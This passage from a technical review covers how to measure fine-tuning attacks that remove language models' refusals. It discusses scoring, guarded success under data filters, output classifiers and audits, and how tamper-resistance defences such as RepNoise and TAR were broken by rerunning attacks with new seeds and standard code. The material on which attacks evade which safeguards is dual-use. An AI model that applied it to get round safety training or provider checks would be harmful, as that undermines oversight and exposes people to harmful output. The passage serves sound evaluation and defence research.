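If the original model scores 0.05, fine-tuning on openly harmful data raises the score to 0.85, and a disguised attack raises it to 0.45, then the disguised attack achieves half of the reference effect (an increase of 0.40 compared with 0.80).

Murphy and colleagues measured how much diluting the harmful data weakens an attack on Google's fine-tuning service, which, unlike its competitors, did not screen training data at the time. They compared datasets that were 2% harmful with datasets that were entirely harmful. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored around 50 percentage points higher on harmfulness after training on the entirely harmful data than after training on the 2% data. The gap was 10 to 20 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which already scored close to the top of the scale after training on the 2% data.

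The reference attack doesn't give the true maximum if another attack scores higher. On GPT-4o, Murphy and colleagues got a StrongREJECT score of about 0.35 with plain harmful examples, and 0.7 or more when they added wording to the requests in both training and testing. Both attacks used the same number of harmful examples, which made up 2% of the data. By the formula above, the second attack would score more than 100% of the "maximum". Murphy and colleagues don't know why the added wording has such a large effect.

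In further experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the differences between attacks depended on the share of harmful examples, the size of the training updates and the number of passes through the data. Every attack had little effect when all three were very low, and all reached about the same maximum when all three were very high. At settings in between, two attacks that added wording to press the model to comply did clearly better than plain harmful data. A third, which added only an irrelevant phrase, sometimes did better and sometimes worse. Plain harmful data is therefore a sound baseline if the attacker has plenty of data and can search thoroughly for the best training settings, but a poor one if either is limited. A model trained only on ordinary data became slightly more harmful, by about the same amount at every setting.

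Part of the advantage might have come from the added wording alone, since some of it works as a jailbreak. Murphy and colleagues checked this by giving the altered requests to models that hadn't been fine-tuned and to models fine-tuned on plain harmful data. The wording had a limited effect on most of the models that hadn't been fine-tuned. On the models fine-tuned on plain harmful data, it achieved only part of what the full attack did. Without these two tests, researchers may attribute to fine-tuning an effect that a prompt alone could produce.

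The quality of the harmful data also matters. A model learns to imitate the answers in its training examples, so vague examples could teach it to give vague answers. That would make the reference too low. Murphy and colleagues used StrongREJECT to verify that their harmful examples were harmful. Openly harmful training can also be done in several ways. In the earlier version of TamperBench, training a small set of added weights on harmful data did at least as well as training all the weights in 14 of 21 models. The most defensible reference is the best result from several openly harmful runs. A researcher who finds a stronger attack of another kind should report its result as the highest observed score.

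### Small gaps near the top of the scale

The leading attacks in TamperBench have means of 0.84, 0.82 and 0.81, which are too close to rank without more information. Because the attacks all ran on the same models, whether a gap between two attacks is significant depends on how much the difference in their scores varies from model to model. A gap of 0.02 over 21 models would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation of those differences were below about 0.04. This threshold assumes that the 21 models are independent, but many of them are closely related.

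Picking the best trial biases an attack's score upward. With StrongREJECT's 313 requests, a score of about 0.84 has a standard error of roughly 0.016, assuming that a tenth of the answers score zero and the rest score about 0.93. If 40 trials were all equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 0.034 too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because the trials use the same requests and so share much of their error. But an attack whose results vary more from trial to trial gains more from picking the best, so the bias could easily differ between two attacks by as much as the gap between their scores.

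The scale also leaves little room for higher scores. After malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still refused 10% of requests on average, and its mean ratings were 4.82 out of 5 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Rescaled to a 0–1 range, the ratings average about 0.95, and multiplying by the 90% of requests that were not refused gives 0.85. Refusals account for about 0.10 of the 0.15 shortfall from the maximum score, and the ratings for only about 0.05. In their rubric, Souly and colleagues also instruct the judge to choose the higher rating when in doubt, which brings the ratings of good and excellent answers closer together.

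Murphy and colleagues ran into this limit with their strongest class of attack, which scored close to the maximum on nearly every model. They point out that StrongREJECT measures whether an answer is direct and clear, but not whether it is correct or complete. Two attacks that both score 0.9 could therefore differ greatly in how much their answers would help someone.

They also calculated confidence intervals for each attack's rank, using 60 requests and allowing for having picked the winner after seeing the results. Their strongest class of attack alone ranked first on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They could place it only among the top two on Claude 3 Haiku and the top three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

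Scores this close together are good evidence that several attacks remove most refusals, but weak evidence that one attack is stronger than another. Testing with fewer harmful examples or less training is more informative for ranking attacks, because Murphy and colleagues found the large differences there. Such tests also show which attacks work for someone with few resources.

### Models that start from different scores

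Comparing models is also difficult because some answer harmful requests before anyone attacks them. In TamperBench, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 and Mistral-7B-Base scored 0.31 before any attack. If an attack raised both scores to 0.85, the increase would be 0.21 for the first and 0.54 for the second, so the attack would appear to have had a much larger effect on the base model.

Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from each model before fine-tuning. The base model refused once and gave four incoherent answers, while the instruction-trained model refused nothing. After fine-tuning on harmful data, both models answered almost every request directly. Very little of the rise in either model's score can be due to the removal of a safeguard, because neither had much of one. The base model's low starting score seems to have come mostly from its poor grasp of instructions, and fine-tuning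 taught it to answer questions. Ten answers per model is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the starting score doesn't measure safety alone.

Adjusting for the starting score only partly helps, because the result depends on the scale. Suppose one model's attack success rate rises from 64% to 89% and another's from 31% to 62%. The second has the larger rise in percentage points, 31 against 25, but the odds of success multiply by about 4.5 for the first model and 3.6 for the second. Young therefore reports both scales. Young also uses a measure that avoids choosing between them, the share of requests refused by the original model that the altered model still refuses. For a model like Mistral-7B-Instruct, this measure would rest on very few requests, which correctly reflects how little there was for an attack to remove.

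It is best to report the score and refusal rate both before and after the attack. The final score alone doesn't distinguish a weakly protected model from a successfully attacked one, and reporting only the rise can make a model that was unsafe from the start look resistant.

The parts of the score also help explain differences between related models. After malicious attacks, the instruction-trained Llama-3-1B refused 12% of requests, compared with 20% for its base version, and gave more specific answers. The version of Qwen3-4B with further training refused more often than its base version, 15% compared with 9%, and its answers were slightly less specific. These results therefore don't show that later training generally makes a model easier or harder to attack.

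### Separating willingness from ability

Souly and colleagues used an unrestricted model to measure how attacks affect a model's ability, separately from its willingness to help. Such a model already answers harmful requests, so a jailbreak has no refusals to remove, and any change in the quality of its answers reflects a change in ability.

Souly and colleagues used Dolphin, a version of Mixtral 8x7B trained not to refuse requests, as their unrestricted model. They applied 37 jailbreaks to the 313 StrongREJECT requests and scored Dolphin's answers. They also gave the same prompts to three safety-trained models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B Instruct, and measured how often these models did not refuse. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in the three models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin.

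Dolphin might just be bad at reading odd prompts, so Souly and colleagues also tested the jailbreaks on GPT-4o, using harmless MMLU questions that it has no reason to refuse. Again, the jailbreaks that overcame the most refusals tended to lower accuracy the most. With only 171 questions, the accuracy for a single jailbreak is uncertain by about 7 percentage points, so the pattern across all 37 is better evidence than any one result. The experiment also measured willingness less reliably than ability, because it detected refusals by searching for refusal phrases.

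Both experiments tested prompts, so their results don't carry over to fine-tuning. A jailbreak is text that a researcher can give to any model, whereas a fine-tuning attack changes one model's weights. To test the attack's effect on ability, the researcher has to repeat the training on an unrestricted model, preferably one made from the same base model as the target. This test requires three scores on the same requests, as in this invented example.

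| Model | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted model | 0.90 |
| Unrestricted model after the attack's training | 0.80 |
| Safety-trained model after the attack's training | 0.70 |

The training lowered the unrestricted model's score by 0.10. Because that model complied with requests both before and after training, the drop reflects a loss of ability. The remaining 0.10 gap between the two trained models is probably due to refusals that survived, which the refusal rate can confirm. The subtraction is only approximate, because refusal training may itself have changed the model's ability, and the attack's data may improve the unrestricted model's answers as well as damage them.

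The main obstacle is finding a suitable unrestricted model. Developers seldom release one, and a model like Dolphin has itself been fine-tuned. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) ask developers to give researchers access to versions without safety training. They also propose a method that doesn't need such access. They use fine-tuning or a standing instruction to make an ordinary model refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then attack the model and check whether its answers are still correct. The original model serves as the unrestricted reference, and the researchers don't have to judge harmful answers.

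They call the loss the jailbreak tax:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy

The accuracy after the attack counts only the questions that the model answers, so any remaining refusals don't affect it directly. One attack, in which another model rewrites the request, had a tax of 91% on school mathematics with Llama 3.1 70B. The model's accuracy fell from about 94% to about 8%. Fine-tuning, another of the eight attacks, largely preserved accuracy in both mathematics and biology. How often an attack overcame refusals was only weakly related to its tax.

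This is the closest of these experiments to a matching test for fine-tuning, but it is probably a favourable case for the attack. Nikolić and colleagues undid the refusals by training on correct answers to questions from the refused subject, which could preserve the model's accuracy as well as get it to answer again. An attacker's harmful examples may contain poor or false answers. The refusals were also new and narrow, so removing them may take less training, and do less damage, than removing a developer's full safety training. A harder test would train the refusals in more thoroughly and attack them with data from a different subject. It would also compare accuracy on the same questions before and after the attack, because an attack that gets answers mainly to easy questions would otherwise seem less damaging than it is.

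## Testing attacks against data filters and output classifiers

An attack on a commercial fine-tuning service may have to get past a data filter before training and an output classifier afterward. The attack's guarded score is therefore the product of several rates.

### The stages of a guarded attack

With these two safeguards in place, the success rate is:

guarded success = a × h × m

- a is the share of training jobs that the filter accepts.
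- h is the share of answers from the accepted models that are harmful.
- m is the share of those harmful answers that the classifier misses.

Without safeguards, a and m are both 1, so the formula reduces to h, the ordinary attack success rate. The table applies the formula to three invented attacks.

| Attack | Jobs accepted (a) | Answers harmful (h) | Harmful answers missed (m) | Guarded success |
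|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but conspicuous | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Weaker but inconspicuous | 1 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.385 |
| Usually rejected | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.09 |

Without safeguards, the conspicuous attack scores 0.90 and the inconspicuous attack scores 0.55. With the classifier, the conspicuous attack scores only about a quarter as high as the inconspicuous one, because the classifier catches 90% of its harmful answers and only 30% of the inconspicuous attack's. The conspicuous attack would still score higher if the classifier caught less than about 57% of its harmful answers.

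The last attack also ends at 0.09, but here the low score comes entirely from the filter rejecting jobs. An attacker who gets a single job accepted has a model that gives harmful answers 90% of the time. Reporting only the final 0.09 hides this difference.

The formula is exact only if each rate is measured on what passed the previous stage. A classifier's catch rate on a standard collection of harmful text can be very different from its catch rate on a particular attacked model's answers. The value of h must also come from models trained on data that the filter accepted, so an unguarded score of 0.90 can't be used if it came from data that the filter would reject.

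With a graded measure such as the StrongREJECT score, a blocked answer counts as zero. Suppose half of a model's answers are detailed and score 0.9, and the other half are vague and score 0.4. If the classifier catches 90% of the detailed answers and 20% of the vague ones, 45% of all answers still get through, but the average score drops from 0.65 to about 0.2 because most of the answers that get through are vague.

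Researchers can measure h and m separately on their own machines by saving the model's answers before any are blocked and running the classifier on them. On a commercial service, they may see only the final reply. If they can't tell whether the model refused or the provider blocked the answer, they can measure only the product of h and m.

### How a filter weakens attacks that it accepts

A data filter lowers an attack's score by rejecting some jobs, which lowers a, and by forcing the attacker to submit milder data, which lowers h. Counting rejections measures only the first effect.

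In 2025, Murphy and colleagues tested fine-tuning attacks on services that screened training data and on one that didn't. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock, where they fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, both screened the data, so they had to keep the harmful share small. Google's Vertex AI had no filter, and removing the limit on harmful data there raised harmfulness by around 50 percentage points on Gemini 1.5 Flash but by only 10 to 20 on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

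These gaps estimate how much a filter enforcing such a limit would have weakened the attack, which is a large amount on the older model and a modest amount on the newer one. Murphy and colleagues suggest that providers may need to set a filter's sensitivity according to how vulnerable the model is to attack. A filter's success in protecting one model is therefore poor evidence that it will protect the next.

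A fair test gives the attacker the same freedom to adapt. This invented example shows three versions of one attack on a service with a filter.

| Training data | Jobs accepted (a) | Answers harmful (h) | a × h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely harmful | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Partly diluted | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Heavily diluted | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.405 |

A researcher who submits only the entirely harmful data will report that the filter cut the attack's score from 0.95 to zero. An attacker who tries all three versions will choose the heavily diluted one and get a product of 0.405. On a model as vulnerable as Gemini 2.0 Flash, h for that version might be 0.80 instead of 0.45, which would raise the product to 0.72.

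The researcher also needs to train an unguarded model on the diluted data. Without that control, a low score for the guarded model could mean either that the classifier caught the answers or that dilution had already made the attack ineffective.

### What a rejected job measures

A fine-tuning job rejected by the data filter counts as a failed attack and scores zero, but it should be labeled as rejected in the results, because a model that refused every request would also score zero. A rejected job doesn't show how the model would behave if similar data got through.

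One rejection is also weak evidence about a class of attack. If acceptance varies at random between datasets of the same kind, the exact 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate after one rejection in one attempt runs from 0% to 97.5%. Testing several datasets of each kind gives a better estimate.

Researchers should also record what the attacker learns from a rejection. Microsoft says its service names the categories of harm that caused a job to fail and does not charge for the job. This helps an honest customer who has a few bad examples in a large dataset. In a threat model, though, that feedback is one of the attacker's resources, and the price of training does not limit how many rejected attempts the attacker can make.

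### A grid of attacks and safeguards

*No, of Course I Can!* by Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) contains the most direct published comparison of attacks with and without such safeguards. They fine-tuned three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, gave each attacked model 300 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, and used a language model to judge the answers.

They scored most of the attacks under four conditions: no guard, an output classifier, and two safeguards that control how an answer begins. With the first of these safeguards, the original, unattacked model writes the first few words. With the second, the system imposes a set opening on the answer to every harmful request. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with standard errors of up to about 3 points.

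| Training data | No guard | Output classifier | Opening by original model | Set opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 96% | 82% | 72% | 78% |
| Harmless, older attack A | 56% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Harmless, older attack B | 73% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Harmless, new attack | 56% | 47% | 48% | 65% |
| Ordinary data | 47% | 25% | 14% | 8% |

Without a guard, the new attack ties with one older attack and trails the other by 17 points. It beats ordinary fine-tuning by only 9 points on Llama, 6 on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1 on Gemma-2-9B. A researcher who ran only the unguarded test would have little reason to single out the new attack.

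The safeguards on openings weakened the two older attacks much more than the new one. On Llama and Gemma, the older attacks' scores fell from 37–73% to 3–17%. On Mistral, they fell from 69% and 79% to 17–28%. The new attack kept at least four fifths of its score in every case. Under the set opening, it scored 9 points higher than it did without safeguards on Llama and 8 points higher on Mistral. Each rise is a little over twice its standard error if the two sets of answers are independent, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

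Openly harmful data remained the strongest attack on Llama under every safeguard in the table, but a data filter is likely to reject it before fine-tuning starts.

Kazdan and colleagues also tested an attack that hides harmful content in a code. It reached only 8% to 15% without a guard. They left the table cells for its guarded results blank because neither the classifiers nor the original models could decode the text. Treating those blanks as zeros would be a mistake, since a classifier that cannot decode an answer cannot reliably block it.

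### One classifier, many catch rates

Dividing each published score under the output classifier by the published unguarded score gives the share of harmful answers that the classifier missed, which is m in the stage formula.

| Attack | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older attack A | 34% | 70% | 94% |
| Older attack B | 15% | 22% | 13% |
| New attack | 84% | 89% | 56% |
| Ordinary data | 54% | 62% | 22% |

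A single classifier missed between 13% and 94% of the harmful answers, depending on the attack and the model. For older attack A alone, it missed between a third and nearly all of them. Researchers therefore have to measure the classifier's catch rate for each combination of attack and model.

The table also shows that the new attack is not always the most effective. On Mistral, older attack A scored 74% behind the output classifier, twice the new attack's 37%. The new attack's advantage is clearest against safeguards on openings, so whether it matters depends on which safeguards a provider uses.

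### Were the safeguards a fair test?

Kazdan and colleagues chose the two opening safeguards to demonstrate a weakness that they believed the older attacks shared. The results support that belief, but they are much weaker evidence about how the attacks would rank against a provider's real defences, which the researchers did not choose. Kazdan and colleagues present the safeguards as illustrations and do not recommend them as a general defence.

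The set opening also relies on perfect knowledge of which requests are harmful. A provider with such knowledge could simply block those requests, and every attack in the table would score zero. With an imperfect detector, the attack works as usual on the requests that the detector misses. If it finds a share d of the harmful requests, the score is roughly:

d × (score with the set opening) + (1 − d) × (unguarded score)

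For older attack A on Llama, a detector that finds 80% of harmful requests gives 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.56, or about 14%, compared with 3% for a detector that finds them all. This assumes the detector is equally likely to miss any harmful request. The detector would do worse if it missed the ones the attacked model answers most readily.

Having the original model write the opening of each answer avoids this assumption because the rule can apply to every request. But the original model has to be good at refusing, and the rule also changes the opening of ordinary answers, which could hurt performance on a customer's legitimate task. A full comparison would therefore include scores on that task.

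Finally, the older attacks were at a disadvantage because they were not designed with these safeguards in mind, while the new attack was designed with knowledge of both. The grid shows that two existing recipes fail against the safeguards on openings, but adapting those recipes might recover part of the loss.

### The results on commercial models

Kazdan and colleagues then attacked two closed models through the providers' own services, using less training data than for the open models. On Claude 3 Haiku, which they accessed through Amazon, the new attack raised the success rate from 1.3% to 72%. They tried more attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

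| Training on GPT-4o | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6% |
| New attack | 57% |
| Older attack A | 6.0% |
| Ordinary data | 4.3% |
| Older attack B | 1.3% |
| Openly harmful data | Job rejected, entered as 0% |

Four of the five kinds of training data scored below the untouched model, so the results are not simply a ranking of attacks by strength. The shortfall for older attack A could well be chance, since with 300 requests the difference from the untouched model's 8.6% has a standard error of about 2 points. Older attack B's shortfall is too large to explain that way, and fine-tuning seems to have made the service safer, though the same attack did not make any of the open models safer.

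Kazdan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI moderated fine-tuned models more strictly than ordinary ones. If so, the original GPT-4o is the wrong baseline, because it faced weaker safeguards than the attacked versions. The smaller amount of training data might also explain the weak results, but it does not obviously explain a fall below the original model's score. The researchers could not switch off OpenAI's safeguards, so they could not measure any attack on GPT-4o without them. It is therefore unclear whether the older attacks failed to change the model or changed it but had their outputs blocked by a classifier.

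The 57% is more informative because an attack must succeed at every stage to score high with safeguards in place. It shows that in early 2025 one attack using only harmless data could get through OpenAI's data screening, training and whatever moderation followed. OpenAI paid the researchers a $2,000 bounty for reporting it, and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability. Both companies knew about it before publication, so the scores describe the services as they were then.

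GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku were tested through different companies' safeguards, so their scores do not directly compare the two models. The same model can also behave differently on different services. Murphy and colleagues warn that Google's Gemini API had substantially different safety behaviour from Vertex AI, so their results might not carry over. Researchers who test a commercial service need to name the service and the test dates as well as the model.

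### When the judge is also the guard

A researcher who has one good classifier may be tempted to use it twice, first to block harmful answers and then to judge whatever gets through. Let G = 1 when the guard blocks an answer and J = 1 when the judge calls it harmful. The measured rate is:

guarded success = P(J = 1 and G = 0)

If the guard and the judge are the same classifier with the same settings, J and G are always equal, so this probability is zero regardless of the classifier's accuracy. A classifier that missed half of all harmful answers would let them through as the guard and then label them harmless as the judge, and the researcher would wrongly report that the safeguard had stopped the attack completely.

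Using different thresholds for the guard and the judge does not solve the problem. Suppose the classifier gives each answer a score, the guard blocks everything above 0.8, and the judge counts anything above 0.5 as harmful. The measured success rate with the guard in place is then the share of answers that score between 0.5 and 0.8. A harmful answer that the classifier wrongly scores at 0.2 still gets past the guard, and the judge does not count it.

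The same problem can occur in a milder form with two different classifiers if they tend to miss the same harmful answers. Suppose 80% of an attacked model's answers are harmful, the guard misses 30% of those, and the judge misses 10%. The true rate of harmful answers that get past the guard is 0.80 × 0.30, or 24% of all answers.

| How the judge's misses relate to the guard's | Unguarded rate, as judged | Guarded rate, as judged |
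|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.72 | 0.216 |
| All among the answers that the guard missed | 0.72 | 0.16 |

In the second row, a third of the harmful answers that got past the guard are missing from the count. Neither the judge's overall accuracy, which is the same in both rows, nor the unguarded rate shows this. An attack whose answers exploit a weakness shared by the guard and the judge would look like a failure even though it is the most dangerous one tested.

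A judge from a different developer, built in a different way, shares fewer of the guard's mistakes, but it may still share some because developers often train classifiers on similar data. The most useful check is to have people read a sample of the answers that the guard passed and the judge labeled harmless, looking for harmful ones that both missed.

The same circularity can arise when a provider tests finished models before release and withholds any with a harmfulness rate above some limit. If a researcher then tests the released models with the same requests and judge, the measured rate will stay near or below that limit, whatever the attack. To avoid this, the researcher needs requests that the provider did not use.

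### Auditing the finished model

An audit adds a fourth factor to the stage formula, the share of attacked models that the provider releases. Unlike a data filter, an auditor can question the model after training and compare it with the original.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* tested an automated version in 2025. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, had tools for reading the training data, questioning both versions of the model and running a test of harmful requests. It gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers used eight attacks, including the new one by Kazdan and colleagues, and five benign jobs. All had passed OpenAI's existing checks, and each was audited 20 times with each set of tools.

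Every audit needs a threshold risk score for rejecting customers. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more honest customers. The table shows how often audits detected attacks at three false alarm rates.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-request test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
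| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a harmful-request test adapted to the job | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The harmful-request test is the closest to how researchers usually score an attacked model, and by itself it detected less than a fifth of the attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. Several of the attacked models gave few harmful answers to plainly worded requests but many more when someone asked in the way the attacker would. An auditor who had read the training data could work out how to ask. The same problem applies to guarded scores in general, because h will be too low if the researcher does not test the model as its attacker would use it.

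The 56.2% detection rate for the full set of tools is uncertain because it depends on a single benign audit. The five benign jobs had 20 audits each, so a false alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm in 100 audits. With no false alarms allowed, the detection rate was only 6.2%. Even if the 100 audits had been independent, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 5%, and they were not independent, because they covered only five jobs. The full set's advantage over the next best is also uncertain, because it did far worse when no false alarms were allowed.

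Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a false alarm. Some of the benign jobs had unintentionally weakened the model's safety, and the auditor flagged them. The researchers counted those flags as errors because the customer was not an attacker. That is the right way to count for a provider that wants to identify malicious customers, but for one that wants to keep unsafe models out of use, some of those flags were correct.

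### The cost to honest customers

An attack's success rate against a safeguard means little without the safeguard's false alarm rate at the same settings. Suppose one output classifier catches 90% of harmful answers and blocks 20% of ordinary ones, while another catches 80% and blocks 1%. The first looks better by catch rate alone, but few customers would tolerate losing so many ordinary answers. To compare the two fairly, the researcher adjusts their thresholds until both block the same share of ordinary answers, then compares the shares of harmful answers they catch.

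False alarms matter even more for audits, because attackers are rare among customers. Suppose 20 of 10,000 training jobs are attacks. At a detection rate of 56.2% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the audit flags about 11 attacks and 100 honest jobs, so only one flagged job in ten is an attack. If the false alarm rate is really 5%, with 60.1% detection, it flags about 12 attacks and 499 honest jobs. More than half of the jobs in the auditing experiment were attacks, so the share of its flagged jobs that were attacks isn't useful to a provider, though its detection and false alarm rates can still be useful.

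Honest customers have to get through the same stages as attackers, and the pass rates multiply in the same way, so safeguards with small false alarm rates can together be a considerable nuisance. If a filter accepts 98% of benign jobs, an audit passes 99% of those, and a classifier lets through 97% of ordinary answers, the service works as it should about 94% of the time (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97).

Commercial services sometimes raise false alarms. Murphy and colleagues found that Amazon's screening flagged book passages they were using as harmless text. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a model for planning data analysis had failed OpenAI's safety tests. The customer then reran a job that had previously passed, using the same dataset and settings, and it failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update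 to prevent this from happening again. This is one customer's account, but it shows why the date of a rejection should be recorded, because the same submission can get a different result after the provider changes its checks.

The benign jobs in a test also have to resemble what real customers submit. The auditing experiment deliberately included difficult ones, such as text in Kashmiri and insecure programs written for teaching. These help find weaknesses, but they probably produce a higher false alarm rate than a provider would see across all its customers. A provider with many medical or security customers might see a higher rate than the test did, so it is best to report ordinary and difficult cases separately.

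### What customers can fine-tune now

The fine-tuning services behind the best-known scores are closing or now offer other models. OpenAI tightened its restrictions on fine-tuning in July 2026, barring customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days from starting new jobs. On January 14, 2027, it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller versions, and every model that customers fine-tuned from them. After that, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the GPT-4o experiments or query the attacked models.

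OpenAI has also offered reinforcement fine-tuning, in which customers supply a program that grades the model's answers, rather than supplying example answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide listed only o4-mini as available for this method, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned o4-mini.

Google still offers fine-tuning of fairly recent closed models. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) reported in June that Google's documentation listed Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the Gemini 2.5 series. Access may have been uneven, because a customer who posted *Allowlist request* on Google's developer forum that month said they could select only the 2.5 models and asked for permission to fine-tune 3.1 Flash-Lite.

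The checks differ between providers too. OpenAI and Microsoft test a finished model for safety and can withhold it from the customer. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an evaluation that the customer may choose to run after training, rather than an audit by the provider. New measurements are needed to tell whether Google's current service is as open as the one that Murphy and colleagues tested in 2025, or stricter.

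Fine-tuning services for open-weight models are growing. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists several sizes of Gemma 4, and Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises fine-tuning of Qwen, GLM and Kimi into models that the customer owns. The provider can filter the data and audit the result, but a rejected customer can download the same weights and train them elsewhere. For these models, a test of the provider's filter measures how much trouble it causes an attacker who prefers not to train the model themselves.

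## Testing attacks against safeguards trained into the model

Once a model's weights are public, the only safeguards left are those trained into the weights, and an attacker can fine-tune those weights directly. If an attempt fails, the attacker can change the training and try again, as often as time and money allow.

The researcher therefore has to tune the attack separately for each hardened model, using as many trials as for the ordinary one. Otherwise, a low score for the hardened model could result from poor tuning as well as from the defence.

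### RepNoise, TAR and Booster

Representation Noising (RepNoise) trains a model until its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. This is meant to remove the information that an attacker's training would otherwise build on.

Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates short fine-tuning attacks during the hardening and adjusts the weights so that those attacks fail. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, choose weights θ that make this quantity small:

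λ₁ × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

The first term measures how well the simulated attacks succeed, averaged over a set the developers choose. The second measures damage to ordinary abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two.

Booster adds a term to safety training that limits how much a single step of harmful fine-tuning would improve the model's fit to harmful data. An attacker should therefore need more steps.

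### What the developers claimed

The RepNoise paper reports that a hardened Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The paper limits this claim to fine-tuning, and notes that sufficiently aggressive training could still break the defence and that it might work only against data similar to the data used for hardening.

TAR has two forms, one for refusals and one for dangerous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the second with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Llama-3-8B-Instruct without TAR answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In the first version of their paper, they claimed that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

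Tamirisa and colleagues also report that TAR held up unevenly against attacks that train a small set of added weights, and against some settings unlike those in its simulations. This is expected, because the formula's first term covers only the simulated attacks. TAR lowered accuracy on general knowledge by 10.6 percentage points on average, and they did not design it to stop jailbreak prompts. The refusal version had a modest effect. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

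These claims cover only fine-tuning. Two 2026 studies, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* and Kuo, Smith and Yadav's *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that some defences of this kind are vulnerable to attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

### The same attack, run five times

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues published the most detailed check of such claims. They began by changing as little as possible from the original tests. For RepNoise, they used the hardened model its developers had released, along with the developers' code, settings, data and judge.

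The original code fed the training examples to the model in a fixed order and always chose the most likely next word when generating answers, so repeating the test would have given the same reassuring result. Qi, Wei and colleagues turned on random shuffling of the examples and ran each attack five times with different random seeds.

The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, so the original report was accurate but incomplete. At two of the three learning rates (the setting that controls how much each step changes the weights), the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as an attack on the ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat. The developers had happened to test RepNoise on an order of examples that it resisted well. An attacker could get past the defence by running the same attack a few more times.

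TAR's code specified shuffling, but a software library could apparently cancel it or override the chosen seed. Qi, Wei and colleagues fixed this and repeated three attacks from TAR's paper, which had reported that two failed completely and the third raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. Over five runs, the highest accuracy for each attack was above 60%.

It helps to express such a result as the share of the lost accuracy that the attack recovers:

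recovered = (accuracy after attack − accuracy after hardening) / (original accuracy − accuracy after hardening)

The hardened model started at 28.1%, so the attack that reached 60% accuracy recovered 75% of what the hardening had removed. In a later version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues report an average accuracy of 35.2% over 26 attacks, a recovery of only 17%. Both figures can be right because 17% is the recovery from a typical attack on their list, while 75% is what someone gets by repeating one of a few attacks and keeping the best model.

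Five runs of 1,000 steps come to 5,000 steps in total, no more than the longest single attack in TAR's original threat model.

The later version of TAR's paper cites this work. It averages each attack over runs with different seeds and claims resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps rather than thousands. The averages still don't show how the safeguard held up in the worst run.

### Training code and settings

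Qi, Wei and colleagues then kept the RepNoise attack's settings but replaced the developers' training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and tools. The attack became more reliable, and the hardened model was as vulnerable as the ordinary one. The original program had mistakenly counted errors on the filler that pads short examples to a common length, which probably wasted some of the attacker's training. The attacks used to test TAR also became steadier and generally more successful with the standard program.

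The check also showed that about 75% of RepNoise's test questions appeared in the data used to harden and attack the model. This overlap could distort the score in either direction, since the model was trained on those questions during both hardening and the attack. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with 699 test questions that appeared in neither dataset. They again found no significant difference between the hardened and ordinary models after the attack, so the overlap doesn't explain their result.

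For TAR, they also changed the attack's settings slightly. One of the original attacks succeeded only some of the time, but the modified version succeeded consistently. They found the modification by studying the failed attacks, in which the model's training error jumped abruptly in the first few steps and the run never properly recovered. The defence seemed to depend on this early disruption, so they looked for settings that avoided it. The 28 attacks in TAR's original evaluation varied many settings but did not include this combination.

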